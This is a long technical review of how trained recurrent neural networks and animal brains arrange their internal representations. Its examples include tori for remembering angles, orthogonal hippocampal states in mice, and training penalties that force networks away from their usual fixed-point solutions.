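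Perfect recall of two angles nonetheless requires the network's states to form a torus. If two different pairs of angles led to the same state at the end of the delay, the network would give the same answer to both, so every pair needs its own state. The set of all pairs is a torus, and so is any continuous one-to-one image of it. Pellegrino and Chadwick prove more generally that remembering n angles requires an n-dimensional torus. Even when a torus is necessary for the task, though, finding one may reveal little about how well, or by what means, a network stores the angles.

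The metric is more informative. It records how far, and in what direction, the state moves when an input variable changes slightly:

G_ij = (∂x/∂κ_i)·(∂x/∂κ_j)

The diagonal entry G₁₁ is the squared speed of the state as the first variable changes. The off-diagonal entry G₁₂, together with the two speeds, gives the angle between the movements that the two variables produce. The derivatives of the state with respect to these variables obey an equation that contains W, so training can change the metric even when the topology stays the same.

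Pellegrino and Chadwick trained an RNN on a task with two noisy inputs, in which a context cue determined which input's sign the network had to report. Early in the trial, the network's state was about equally sensitive to both inputs. By the time of the report, the state had lost most of its sensitivity to the irrelevant input, and the surface had stretched along the relevant input near the boundary between positive and negative answers. In their memory task, the torus kept its shape during the delay. When the network began to report the angles, the torus shrank along whichever angle the network was not currently reporting, and the readout aligned with the other angle.

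They interpret this warping as how RNNs perform the computation. The measurements fit that view but do not show that warping is required. A network could instead keep the irrelevant input at full size in the readout null space, or turn a rigid torus toward the readout. In the memory task, they found that both the shape of the torus and its position in state space changed during retrieval.

### Why two angles favor a Clifford torus

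Cueva and colleagues argue for a Clifford torus in the two-line memory task partly because a donut is uneven. A donut's tube has radius ρ, and the center of the tube lies at distance R from the central axis. A small change in the angle around the hole moves the state by (R + ρ cos β) times that change, where β is the angle around the tube. With R = 2 and ρ = 1, this factor is 3 on the outer rim and 1 on the inner rim. If the noise is the same everywhere, the error variance for one remembered line is therefore up to nine times larger depending on the value of the other line, even though the task weights all these errors equally. On a Clifford torus, the error variance for each line is the same everywhere.

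Cueva and colleagues argue this informally, but a stricter argument follows from the readout. In some of their simulations, the network reported both orientations, θ and φ, simultaneously. A linear readout then has to produce cos 2θ, sin 2θ, cos 2φ and sin 2φ from the same firing rates. These outputs span four dimensions, and a linear readout cannot add dimensions, so the firing rates must span at least four. A donut confined to three dimensions therefore cannot support exact performance, even without noise.

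The same argument does not require the two planes to be orthogonal. An adaptable readout can separate them as long as they share no direction, although noise causes larger readout errors when the angle between them is small, as in the earlier example with two stored values. Cueva and colleagues write that the task demands orthogonal subspaces, which is too strong for a noiseless network. Their suggestion that orthogonality makes the memories more robust to noise is easier to defend. Near-orthogonal planes appeared with several activation functions, noise levels and output formats, and with two learning algorithms. This is good evidence that training tends to produce them, but it doesn't rule out a network that performs the task with oblique planes.

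Cueva and colleagues also consider networks that report whether the second line is clockwise from the first. An exact Clifford torus does not keep the two answers linearly separable, although they argue that a Clifford torus does and a donut does not. Rotating both lines by 90 degrees leaves the answer unchanged but reverses the sign of all four coordinates, which moves the point p to −p. A linear readout w·p + c that is positive at both points must have c > 0, because the two values average to c. The opposite answer requires c < 0, so no linear readout can give both answers.

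To report the order with a linear readout, the network needs some activity that depends jointly on the two angles, such as a term proportional to cos 2θ sin 2φ. The networks that Cueva and colleagues trained with noise to report the order had a distorted torus. The planes for the two lines were less orthogonal, and the planes for different values of the same line were no longer parallel. Cueva and colleagues attribute the distortion to the networks' correlated errors, but the need for joint activity could also explain it. Under either explanation, adding one output to the same memory task changed which geometry was suitable.

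### Radii, noise and memory error

Mo (2026), in *Symmetry, Defects, and Diffusion in Continuous-Memory Recurrent Networks*, derives the effect of noise on networks that store angles on circles. The architecture places the circles in mutually orthogonal planes and ensures that rotating the state around a circle before an update gives the same result as rotating it afterward. A small displacement along a circle therefore neither fades nor grows, so without noise a stored angle is protected whatever the circle's radius. This symmetry is sufficient for that protection, but Mo does not claim that every successful network has it.

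To find the effect of noise, let A have one column for each angle, giving the direction and speed at which the state moves as that angle changes. A decoder Z must satisfy ZA = I to recover small changes correctly. If the noise has variance σ² per unit time in every direction, the covariance of the decoded angles is at least

σ²(AᵀA)⁻¹

In the proof, any valid decoder is written as the pseudoinverse of A plus a remainder R with RA = 0. The remainder doesn't help recover the angles and can only add noise. For two unit vectors at an angle θ, the formula gives 1/sin²θ, as in the earlier example.

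If the total squared speed is fixed at P and there are q angles, the eigenvalues of AᵀA add up to P, so the smallest is at most P/q. The worst error variance is then at least σ²q/P, and the network reaches this minimum only if the columns of A are orthogonal and equally long. For separate circles, the radii must be equal.

Mo tested the prediction with two circles whose squared radii added up to 2, setting the ratio of the radii to values from 1 to 8 (at 8, the radii are about 1.40 and 0.18). Without noise, the error stayed near 0.135 radians at every ratio, as expected, because the decoder reads only the angle on each circle. With noise, the error after 256 steps for the worse of the two angles rose from 0.20 radians at equal radii to 0.84 at a ratio of 8, and it rose in all six matched sets of networks.

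In a second experiment, some networks could learn their radii. The experiment compared five arms of 20 networks each, with initial recurrent weights and training data matched across arms. All the networks with learnable radii started from a ratio of 8.

| Arm | Final ratio of radii | Error with noise (radians) | Error without noise (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed poor geometry | 8.00 | 0.845 | 0.103 |
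| Learnable, trained without noise | 8.07 | 0.852 | 0.103 |
| Learnable, trained with noise | 1.76 | 0.232 | 0.121 |
| Learnable, trained without noise but with a geometric penalty | 1.76 | 0.229 | 0.103 |
| Fixed ideal geometry | 1.00 | 0.179 | 0.103 |

Training without noise left the poor geometry almost unchanged, because changing it would not have reduced the task loss. Noise and the geometric penalty each brought the radii much closer together and removed most of the extra error. Training with noise also raised the noiseless error by about 0.018 radians, while the penalty did not measurably raise it. Neither method made the radii equal within the 180 training updates, and both remained worse than the fixed ideal geometry.

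Equal radii are thus unnecessary for noiseless memory in these networks but very helpful under even noise. The penalty is a rescaled version of the predicted error variance, so it doesn't independently test a feature found in trained networks. Its success mainly confirms that the formula predicts memory error over hundreds of nonlinear steps. The experiment also lacks a sham constraint. Because every arm includes the built-in symmetry, the experiment can't show whether a network without it would need similar radii.

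The ideal geometry depends on the noise. In networks with four angles, Mo made the noise variance up to 64 times larger in some planes than in others. The total error variance is then smallest when each squared radius is proportional to the square root of the noise variance in its plane, so noisier planes have larger circles. Under this uneven noise, networks trained with a penalty matched to it had a mean squared error of 0.0175, compared with 0.0236 for networks trained toward equal radii. Under even noise, the ranking reversed, with errors of 0.0384 for the networks trained with the matched penalty and 0.0242 for those trained toward equal radii.

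Uneven noise can also make oblique directions preferable to orthogonal ones. For noise with covariance Q, Mo's formula for the smallest possible error covariance becomes (AᵀQ⁻¹A)⁻¹. Suppose the noise variance is 1 along one axis and 4 along another, and a network stores two values along the directions (1, 2) and (1, −2), which are about 127 degrees apart. The best decoder recovers each value with an error variance of 0.5. Replacing the second direction with (2, −1), which has the same length and is orthogonal to (1, 2), lowers the variance for the second value to 0.32 but raises it for the first to 0.68. In this example, orthogonality leaves the total error variance unchanged and makes the less precise memory worse.

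## Comparing networks trained without constraints on their geometry

For most tasks, nobody has proved which geometry a network needs, so researchers study trained networks. In the simplest design, they train many networks on one task from different random initial weights, keep those that reach a common level of performance, and measure a geometric feature in each. A network that succeeds without the feature shows that the feature isn't strictly necessary. If the feature varies among the successful networks, researchers can also test whether it varies with the networks' behavior.

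If all n independently trained networks have the feature, the 95% upper limit on the share of all such networks that lack it is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 10% for 30 networks and 1.5% for 200. This limit applies only to networks trained with the same procedure, so it does not cover alternatives like those Qian and Pehlevan found by adding a penalty.

### Orthogonal states in mice but not in most networks

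In *Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus*, Sun, Winnubst and colleagues (2025) trained 11 mice to run along a virtual corridor for water. On each trial, water was available at either a near or a far reward site, and a pattern on the walls early in the corridor showed which. Everything else looked the same on both types of trial, including the two reward sites and several stretches of plain gray wall, so a mouse had to remember the pattern after passing it.

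Sun and colleagues imaged thousands of neurons in CA1, a part of the hippocampus, while the mice learned. They averaged each neuron's activity over every 5 cm of corridor and correlated the patterns between the two types of trial. In most mice, different gray stretches at first produced moderately similar patterns, but this similarity had fallen sharply by the third session. The patterns for the two trial types also separated, usually first in the stretch before the far site and later in the stretch before the near one. Eventually, the two trial types produced nearly orthogonal patterns along most of the corridor, except at the beginning and end, probably because a mouse there has no information about which type of trial comes next.

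Sun and colleagues then turned the corridor into a sequence of symbols, such as gray wall, reward site and water, and trained networks to predict the next symbol. RNNs with sigmoid or rectified linear (ReLU) activation functions, the latter of which set negative values to zero, predicted the sequence accurately, but their states for the same symbol on the two types of trial stayed highly correlated. States also stayed highly correlated in transformers and in LSTMs, which are RNNs with gates that control what they store. Orthogonal states are therefore unnecessary for this prediction task in all of these networks.

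LSTMs did develop orthogonal states when Sun and colleagues added a penalty on the correlation between trial types. RNNs with a softmax activation function developed them without a penalty. Softmax takes the exponential of each unit's input and divides it by the sum over all units, so one unit can become more active only if others become less active. Because all the activities are positive, two patterns can be nearly orthogonal only if they use almost entirely different units. Competition makes this more likely by concentrating activity in a few units. A spiking network with similar competition also developed orthogonal states, using a local learning rule and no task loss. In these simulations, the architecture and the loss determined whether the states became orthogonal, although the sequence was the same.

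The networks predicted symbols, while the mice ran and licked for water, so the simulations don't show that a mouse could do without orthogonal states. Such states may also help with later learning. Three of the mice then learned new wall patterns in an average of 147 trials, compared with 483 for the original pair of patterns, and their neural activity outside the pattern region stayed much the same. This fits the idea that they reused existing states, but general practice with the task could also have made them faster.

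### Why similar states can give different outputs

A network can predict accurately from highly correlated states because its readout can be insensitive to most of what the states have in common. Suppose three units have activities (10, 1, 0) on one type of trial and (10, 0, 1) on the other. The cosine of the angle between these states is 100/101, so they are only about 8 degrees apart. A readout with weights (0, 1, −1) gives the first unit zero weight and produces +1 for one state and −1 for the other. In the second and third units alone, the states are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are orthogonal.

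Sun and colleagues conclude that perfect performance requires orthogonality only in the subspace that the readout uses, but prediction does not require even that. If the states were (10, 1, 0.5) and (10, 0.5, 1), they would be about 37 degrees apart in the plane of the last two coordinates, and the same readout would give +0.5 and −0.5. Doubling the readout weights would restore the original outputs.

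The outputs don't have to differ for much of the corridor, because in the symbol sequences the correct next symbol is the same on both types of trial throughout the gray stretch before each reward site. The predictions have to diverge only at the site, where the next symbol is water on one type of trial and a repeat of the site's symbol on the other. The network must carry the trial type through the gray stretch, but a small difference in the readout null space is enough for that. A noisy brain might need a wider separation than these networks, whose inputs were exact symbols.

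### Several geometries for one inference

Networks can also solve the same task with several distinct geometries. In transitive inference, a subject learns that A ranks above B and B above C, and must infer that A ranks above C. In *Emergent neural dynamics and geometry for generalization in a transitive inference task*, Kay, Biderman and colleagues (2024) trained RNNs on seven items, A to G, each represented by a random input pattern. The network received one item, waited through a delay, received a second item and chose the higher-ranking one. Training included only neighboring pairs such as A and B.

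Kay and colleagues trained 200 networks in each of ten settings. In half the settings, training could change both the input and recurrent weights, while in the other half the input weights stayed fixed at random values. Each half had five levels of constraint, which combined different sizes of initial weights with different penalties on large weights and high activity. All 2,000 networks learned the training pairs, and 1,673 also chose correctly on every new pair.

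Strongly constrained networks with trainable input weights had the most intuitive solution. Their states for the seven items lay along a line in order of rank. During the delay, the activity rotated by about half a cycle, which reversed the line, and the second item then moved the state along the original direction. If the items have values from 3 for A to −3 for G, showing B and then D gives −2 + 0 = −2, and the negative sign means that the first item ranks higher. Showing D and then B gives 0 + 2 = 2, so the second ranks higher. The network in effect subtracts the first item's value from the second's, which also works for pairs not included in training.

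A straight line is unnecessary for this inference, because other networks generalized without one. On an index of straightness from 0 to 1, where random patterns score about 0.28, the most constrained networks with trainable inputs averaged 0.91 at the end of the delay, and the least constrained averaged 0.39. Of the 200 least constrained networks, 162 chose correctly on every new pair. Some networks arranged the items in order along a V. When the input weights were fixed, the states at the start of the delay were no straighter than chance, but 721 of those 1,000 networks still generalized fully.

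The line might still help networks generalize. Among networks with fixed inputs, the number that generalized fell from 200 at the strongest constraint to 65 at the weakest, and the states at the end of the delay formed a less straight line. But these settings also differed in their initial weights and penalties, either of which could affect generalization independently of the line. Kay and colleagues measured geometry only in the networks that generalized, so their results can't show whether the 327 that failed lacked a line.

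An intuitive geometry may also be a poor guide to how people solve the task. Kay and colleagues analyzed responses from 292 people and found that they usually responded faster when an item from either end of the order, A or G, came first. The most constrained networks with trainable inputs consistently responded faster when the end item came second.

### A geometry that depends on the delay

Small changes to a task can determine whether a geometry appears. In *A recurrent neural network model of prefrontal brain activity*, Piwek, Stokes and Summerfield (2023) trained 30 RNNs to remember two colors shown at different locations. After a delay, a "retro-cue" indicated which location mattered, and after another delay the network reported the color from that location. The networks represented the colors at each location as a ring. The planes of the two rings were roughly orthogonal before the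 cue and roughly parallel after it, with matching colors in matching positions, as in recordings from monkey prefrontal cortex. The task seems like it might require this arrangement, because one readout can then report the color from either location.

Piwek and colleagues trained 30 networks at each of eight lengths of the second delay, keeping the total trial length constant, to find out when the parallel planes appear. When the second delay lasted fewer than three time steps, the planes did not become significantly more aligned after the cue, and the networks read the cued color from separate planes. With longer delays, the planes became parallel. Selecting and reporting a color therefore doesn't require parallel planes, although Piwek and colleagues suggest that they may make a color easier to maintain over a longer delay. The short-delay networks don't show whether the long-delay task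 requires parallel planes, because they never had to perform it.

In another version, the cue was correct on only 75% or 50% of trials, and a later probe definitively identified the color to report. The planes became parallel only after the probe. This timing makes sense because the network has no reliable information about which color to convert into a common format until then.

The choice of measure can affect whether a network counts as having a geometric feature. Piwek and colleagues calculated the angle between planes after reducing the activity to three dimensions, where any two planes through the same point share at least a line. They also calculated an alignment index, the share of one location's variance that lies in the other's subspace. In networks trained with delays of varying length, the average angle after the cue was about 3 degrees, which suggests the planes were nearly parallel.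 But the alignment index was only 0.13, compared with 0.09 before the cue, so most of the activity for the two locations still lay in different subspaces. A claim that all these networks have parallel planes would therefore depend heavily on using the angle as the measure.

Parallel planes also don't guarantee good performance outside the training conditions. Networks trained with a fixed delay developed parallel planes and had an average error of about 16 degrees at that delay. At new delay lengths, their error was above 80 degrees, compared with 90 for random guessing.

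### Geometry over the course of learning

If a certain level of performance requires a feature, the feature must be present whenever an animal or network performs at that level. Researchers can therefore test a claim that a task requires orthogonal states by checking whether the states separate during learning as performance improves.

Sun and colleagues found that the neural patterns of the mice in the corridor separated while their licking became more accurate, so the mice broadly pass this test. The ReLU networks fail it because they became accurate without separating their states. This contrast suggests that orthogonal states might matter more for the mouse's performance than for the network's. But the same experience could have improved the licking and separated the patterns independently. Some mice also had strongly separated patterns from the beginning, before they had mastered the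 task, so separation alone was not enough for expert performance.

The order in which patterns separate can also help distinguish models that end up with the same geometry. Sun and colleagues tested a hidden Markov model that assigns many possible hidden states to each symbol and learns the transitions between them. Of the models that reached orthogonal states, it was the only one that consistently separated the stretch before the far site first, as the mice usually did. This match depends on how the corridor is converted into symbols. When the water symbol came before the symbol for the reward site, the model often separated the near stretch first.

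Measuring a network only before and after training can miss important changes in between. In Piwek and colleagues' untrained networks, the two color planes were orthogonal before the cue because the colors arrived through separate input channels. Midway through training, when the loss had plateaued at about half its initial value, the planes were parallel both before and after the cue. By the end of training, they were again orthogonal before the cue and parallel after it.

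The loss fell again as the orthogonal planes returned, which fits the idea that these planes keep the two colors from interfering before the cue. However, many other properties of the networks changed during the same period. Orthogonal planes are not sufficient, since the untrained networks had them and could not do the task.

### How much solutions vary

These examples don't show how much trained networks vary in general, or how much of that variation depends on the experimenter's choices. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 3,400 RNNs on four tasks. The tasks were to remember the latest values of several binary signals, compare two pulses separated by a delay, generate sine waves, and track a position from speed and direction. They trained 50 networks per condition and stopped training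 each one soon after it reached a fixed error threshold for its task.

Huang and colleagues measured the spread of solutions in three ways:

- For dynamics, they fitted a linear rule that predicts a network's next state from its recent states, and compared the rules of two networks after the best possible rotation.
- For weights, they compared the recurrent weights of two networks after the best possible reordering of the units.
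- For behavior, they doubled the length of the delay or the whole trial and took the standard deviation of the networks' errors.

| Change to the task or training | Spread in dynamics | Spread in weights | Spread in behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| More complex task | Falls | Rises | Falls |
| Stronger feature learning | Falls | Rises | Rises |
| Wider network | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Stronger regularization | Falls | Falls | Falls |

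A task was more complex if it had more input and output channels, a longer delay or an additional output. "Feature learning" is the extent to which training reshapes a network's internal activity, rather than leaving the network to rely on its random initial features. Huang and colleagues controlled for feature learning when they varied width, because wider networks otherwise tend to change less during training. Regularization here means a penalty that favors sparse or low-rank recurrent weights.

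Fewer kinds of dynamics can plausibly solve a more demanding task. Such tasks also push the weights farther from their different starting points, which may explain why the final weights are more spread out. Stronger feature learning made the dynamics more alike but raised the average error on longer trials and the spread of that error, possibly because the networks overfitted the training trials. Networks can therefore have similar losses and dynamics in training but behave differently in new conditions.

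Two sets of trials from the same network differed in dynamics by about a tenth as much, on average, as two different networks did, so the differences between networks were not just measurement noise. But the table is not direct evidence about geometry. When Huang and colleagues compared the networks' activity patterns without regard to their order in time, how much the networks differed did not consistently follow the trends in the table. They used singular vector canonical correlation analysis, which finds directions in two networks whose activity is highly correlated. It largely ignores stretching and shearing within the directions it retains, so two networks could score as similar even if the angles between their planes differed.

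An average distance between networks is also a poor test of necessity, because a single network that solves the task without the feature would disprove necessity but hardly change the average. A search for such exceptions should therefore measure the feature in every network. It should also vary the width, regularization and random seed, because if 50 wide, heavily regularized networks all share a feature, their width and regularization may be partly responsible.

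### Geometry and reaction time

When all the networks succeed, differences in their geometry may still be related to how they behave. In *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*, Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues (2024) studied a task in which a cue signals whether a monkey should repeat its last choice or switch. Each rule had two cues, a rectangle and a square, so the cue's shape did not determine the rule. Two monkeys were equally accurate, but recordings from their prefrontal cortex showed different geometries.

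Fascianelli and colleagues described these geometries by training a decoder to identify the rule from activity in some task conditions and testing it on others. If the decoder succeeds, the rule changes the activity in roughly the same direction across conditions. They tested shape the same way. While the cue was visible, only the shape decoder generalized in the first monkey, and only the rule decoder generalized in the second. Reaction times also varied mainly with shape in the first monkey and with the rule in the second.

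Fascianelli and colleagues trained 80 RNNs on the task by reinforcement learning, stopping each one when it completed at least 99% of trials and chose correctly on at least 90% of those. The trained networks' geometries ranged from shape-dominated to rule-dominated, so neither kind is necessary for this level of accuracy. Networks in which shape generalized better than the rule also tended to have reaction times that depended more on shape (correlation 0.39, or about 15% of the variance in the reaction-time measure).

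The geometry may influence the reaction times, but the networks also differed in how long they trained. Those that needed more trials to reach the threshold tended to represent the rule more strongly than shape (correlation −0.48 between the number of trials and the advantage for shape). Fascianelli and colleagues suggest that some networks began with weights close to a solution, learned quickly and kept much of the shape information in their inputs. If so, the initial weights could have affected both the geometry and the reaction times, without either affecting the other. The two monkeys may have differed in a similar way, since the second monkey needed longer training.

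Piwek and colleagues compared 100 networks trained to the same loss and found that those with more parallel planes for uncued colors took longer to train, even though the networks never had to report these colors. The alignment of the planes for cued colors, which the networks did have to report, did not predict training time. The correlation for uncued colors is also hard to interpret, because the more parallel planes might have slowed learning, or a slow start might have left the planes more parallel. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would have to change the planes while keeping the initial weights and training trials the same.

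## Penalizing the usual geometry during training

When ordinary training keeps producing the same geometry, the most direct way to test whether the task requires it is to add a penalty on that geometry to the task loss. The experimenter then checks whether the penalty removed the geometry and whether the networks still learn the task.

Qian and Pehlevan designed a method, Iterative Neural Similarity Deflation, that raises a network's loss if it resembles another network trained in the ordinary way. Because the penalty doesn't single out a feature such as an angle, the experimenter doesn't have to guess in advance which part of the usual solution matters.

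### Training a network to differ from a reference

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a reference network on the task loss alone.
2. Start a second network from new random weights. On each batch of trials, give both networks the same inputs and record their firing rates at every time step.
3. Project each network's firing rates into its own readout null space, which removes the part that affects the output at that moment.
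4. Measure how well a linear map can predict the reference's remaining activity from the second network's, and add this score to the second network's loss.

The second network therefore minimizes

L′ = L + λ S(R₂⊥, R₁⊥)

where L is the task loss, R₁⊥ and R₂⊥ are the projected firing rates of the reference and the second network, and λ is the strength of the penalty. Apart from a small term for numerical stability, the score is

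S(X, Y) = 1 − min_M ‖XM − Y‖² / ‖Y‖²

where the minimum is over all linear maps M. The score is 1 if some map predicts the reference perfectly, and 0 if no map does better than predicting zero. Qian and Pehlevan call the resulting network alt-1. They then train a third network, alt-2, with a penalty for resembling either of the first two.

Step 3 exempts the output-related activity because two successful networks must share it. If both produce the target output, the second network's readout is a linear map from its firing rates to the reference's output. Without the exemption, the penalty would raise the loss for correct answers.

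Step 4 predicts the reference from the new network because, if the direction were reversed, a network could keep the old solution and avoid most of the penalty by adding irrelevant activity. Suppose the reference holds a number a in one unit, and a second network holds a in one unit and irrelevant activity 10n in another, where a and n are independent and have the same variance. The reference then predicts only 1/101 of the second network's variance, or about 1%, so a penalty on that prediction would almost vanish even though the old solution is intact. The second network still predicts the reference perfectly, because the map can use only the first unit.

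Qian and Pehlevan derive the general case. Suppose the reference's activity occupies k dimensions over P recorded states. Enough random activity in other dimensions of the second network then lowers the reference-to-second-network score to about k/P, while the score in the other direction stays at 1. For a three-dimensional solution recorded over 32 trials of 100 steps, k/P is 3/3,200, or about 0.1%. Comparing tables of distances has the same weakness, because the random activity dominates the distances.

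Applying any invertible linear change to the second network's activity also leaves this score the same, because M can undo the change. If the reference holds two memories in orthogonal planes, a network that holds them in planes 30 degrees apart would still incur the full penalty. The method therefore tests whether a network can perform the task when no linear decoder can recover the reference's null-space activity, which is a more drastic change than removing orthogonality. It can't show whether the task requires orthogonality.

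### Three tasks without the usual fixed points

Qian and Pehlevan applied the method to three memory tasks and also trained 40 standard networks on each task from varied initial weights. These networks learned essentially one solution per task, and it always relied on fixed points, which are states where activity stops changing as long as the input stays constant.

In the first task, a context cue selects one of two noisy input streams, and the network has to output that stream's running sum. In the standard networks, activity moved to a different region of state space for each context. Each region contained a line of approximate fixed points, and the position along the line stored the sum. Alt-1 had no such lines. Its activity oscillated, and its trajectories in the two contexts differed more in shape than in location. A linear decoder could identify the context accurately from a standard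 network's activity, but alt-1 required a nonlinear decoder for similar accuracy. Linear estimates of the irrelevant stream's strength were consistent in standard networks but often wrong in alt-1.

In the second task, three input channels deliver occasional upward or downward pulses, and each of three outputs must hold the sign of the latest pulse in its channel. The usual solution has eight stable fixed points at the corners of a cube, one for each combination of signs. Alt-1 had no fixed points that stabilized any of the eight outputs. Alt-2 had fixed points at the corners, but they were unstable. Both networks performed the task with slight but noticeable output errors.

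The third task, MemoryPro, presents an angle and removes it for 10 to 80 time steps, after which the network must report it. Standard networks hold the angle on a ring of fixed points in the readout null space. When the response begins, the ring rotates out of that space so that the readout can detect it. In alt-1, activity rotated throughout the memory phase, and the direction that best decoded the angle rotated with it. A simple version of this code stores a number a as the state (a cos ωt, a sin ωt). A fixed decoder that reads the first coordinate gives a at the start, zero after a quarter of a cycle and −a after half a cycle, even though the memory does not weaken.

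Several checks suggest that the penalized networks had different solutions from the standard networks. In MemoryPro, their activity still partly predicted the standard networks' full activity, but not after projection into the readout null spaces. The remaining similarity was therefore in the part of the activity that the task itself requires. In all three tasks, the penalized networks also differed substantially from the standard ones on a separate measure that compares how activity changes over time.

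### Performance in familiar and unfamiliar conditions

Under conditions like those in training, the standard networks usually performed better than the penalized ones. The results were more mixed when Qian and Pehlevan tested the networks on noisier inputs, longer trials or a longer memory phase:

- **Running sum:** alt-2 moderately outperformed the standard networks when the inputs were very noisy, and it remained accurate on longer trials.
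- **Three signs:** most networks performed almost identically, but alt-2 had a moderate advantage under high noise.
- **MemoryPro:** alt-1 did clearly better than the standard networks when the noise was high and the memory phase took up most of the trial, but clearly worse when the memory phase was short. Alt-2 never did better than the standard networks, and Qian and Pehlevan suggest that it simply failed to learn the task as well.

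The advantages are hard to attribute to the new solutions. Each task has only one alt-1 and one alt-2 network to compare with 40 standard ones, so lucky initial weights could explain the differences. There was also no sham constraint, so the penalty may have improved performance under noise simply by making training harder.

Some independent evidence supports the idea that rotation helps a memory resist noise. Ritter and Chadwick (2026), in *Efficient Working Memory Maintenance via High-Dimensional Rotational Dynamics*, optimized networks for robust and energy-efficient memory and found that the networks developed rotating activity. The editors of eLife, which published the work, call the evidence incomplete, partly because the training and analysis covered only linear networks.

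### Which features the tasks can do without

One counterexample is enough to disprove strict necessity, so the small number of penalized networks matters less here. At the accuracy these networks reached, none of the three tasks requires a memory held in stable fixed points. The preference for that solution in all 120 standard networks therefore reflects how those networks learned.

Fixed points may still be necessary to reach the standard networks' higher accuracy on these tasks. How long the memory must last also matters. In the three-sign task, each channel had a 10% chance of a pulse at every step, so a sign usually had to last only about ten steps, or two time constants. Fewer than 1% of waits between pulses exceed 50 steps. A slowly drifting or oscillating memory may be adequate for such short intervals but fail over much longer ones. MemoryPro is a harder test because its memory phase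 lasted up to 16 time constants in training.

The first two tasks require a stable linear code for the memory, because the network must report its memory at every moment through a fixed linear readout. That readout is a stable linear decoder, so no penalty could remove the code from a network that performs well. The penalized networks show only that the running-sum task doesn't require a stable linear code for other variables, such as the context and the irrelevant stream. In MemoryPro, the network doesn't have to report the angle until the response, and alt-1 shows that the angle's linear code can change throughout the delay.

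### What a penalty can miss

A network trained with a linear penalty can still encode the same information nonlinearly. Suppose the reference represents the context as c, which is either 1 or −1. A second network could have one unit with activity p, which is randomly 1 or −1 on each trial, and another with activity cp. No weighted sum of the two predicts c, but their product is cp², which equals c. The context decoding results for alt-1 are consistent with nonlinear encoding, because a nonlinear decoder recovered most of what a linear one missed.

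A memory can also remain constant without a fixed point. If one oscillation has phase ωt and another has phase ωt + α, both keep changing, but the difference between them is always α. Qian and Pehlevan note that their solutions resemble an earlier theory of memory based on such phase differences. The networks may therefore store the memory in a different constant quantity, which a search for fixed points or a linear decoder would not detect.

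If a network kept its usual geometry under this penalty, that would not show that the task requires it, because the penalty may be too weak. Qian and Pehlevan set λ to 0.05, and the score can't exceed 1, so keeping the reference's solution unchanged would add at most 0.05 to alt-1's loss. For comparison, outputting zero throughout the three-sign task gives a loss of nearly 3. If every alternative raised the task loss by more than 0.05, the old solution would still have the lowest total loss. A penalty can also succeed only partly. In the running-sum task, alt-2's activity still partly predicted the standard networks' activity, whereas alt-1's did not predict it at all.

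The term added for numerical stability could also let a network evade the penalty, because it makes the penalty insensitive to very weak activity. With 32 trials of 100 steps, a perfect copy of the reference's activity along one direction would incur only a quarter of the usual penalty if its typical size were about 0.0006, on a scale where firing rates range from −1 to 1. Noise enters these networks only through their inputs, so the network could in principle still use a copy this small. Computing the score without the stability term after training would reveal such a copy.

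### Restricting how information enters a memory

An experimenter can also restrict where activity starts without changing the rest of the dynamics. Stroud, Watanabe and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal information loading into working memory explains dynamic coding*, did this with 50-unit networks that had to remember which of six locations a cue had marked. Each cue had its own stable state, toward which activity moved during the delay. They represented the cue by the network's activity at the start of the delay and optimized that activity, within a limit on its size, so that a decoder could identify the cue at the end of the delay.

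They then restricted the starting activity either to the five-dimensional subspace that distinguishes the six stable states or to directions orthogonal to it. In networks with symmetric recurrent weights, where the connection from unit i to unit j equals the one from j to i, starting in the subspace did no harm, but starting in the orthogonal directions substantially impaired memory, and activity often settled into the wrong state. In networks without the symmetry constraint, the results reversed, and starting in the subspace impaired memory.

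A network of two linear units shows how an orthogonal start can help. Suppose

dx₁/dt = 3x₂ and dx₂/dt = −x₂

The first unit excites itself just enough to cancel its leak, so it holds whatever value it receives. The second unit decays but excites the first while it does. The first unit stays at 1 if the network starts at (1, 0), but rises from 0 to 3 if the network starts at (0, 1). The start at (0, 1) overtakes the start at (1, 0) only after about 0.4 time constants. The best starting state of length 1 is (0.32, 0.95), which is about 72 degrees from the direction of the stored memory and brings the first unit to 3.16. In a symmetric linear network, activity orthogonal to the direction of the stored memory never feeds into it, so the best start is along that direction.

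The memory task doesn't require an orthogonal start, because the symmetric networks performed it without one. An orthogonal start is an advantage in other networks, but it isn't strictly necessary there either. In simulations of noisy linear networks, Stroud and colleagues found that poorer starting directions could support equally accurate decoding at the end of the delay if the noise was lower. In the two-unit example, starting at (1, 0) gives a final signal 3.16 times smaller than the best start, so the standard deviation of the noise would have to be smaller by the same factor to compensate.

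Stroud and colleagues also found that ordinary training doesn't always favor stable states. When the delay had a fixed length and the loss counted only the response, the networks passed through a sequence of states and had no attractors. *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs (2025)* reports that networks can learn to remember using either slowly changing states or repeating cycles, depending on the task and the training settings. A penalty is therefore most useful for tasks where ordinary training keeps producing the same solution.

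### Penalties on one named feature

A penalty on a single geometric feature, such as orthogonality, rotation or parallel coding, would allow a more specific conclusion than a penalty on overall resemblance. Few studies of recurrent networks have used one. Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, come close with networks that judge either the color or the motion of a stimulus, depending on context. The networks' representation of the context inhibits their representation of the irrelevant stimulus feature. They normally constrained the inputs to be orthogonal, but networks trained without this constraint developed the same mechanism.

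The mechanism therefore doesn't depend on enforcing orthogonality, but it might still depend on orthogonality itself. The input directions could have stayed nearly orthogonal without the constraint, because two random directions in the state space of a 50-unit network are usually within about 10 degrees of orthogonal. A penalty that pushed the input directions toward each other would be a stronger test.

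*Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization (2025)* describes training a recurrent network with a penalty on mutual information, which measures how much one part of the activity reveals about another. The network still learned to hold two independent bits, with success defined as correct output on more than 90% of time steps. However, mutual information is a statistical property, and lowering it doesn't determine any particular angle or distance.

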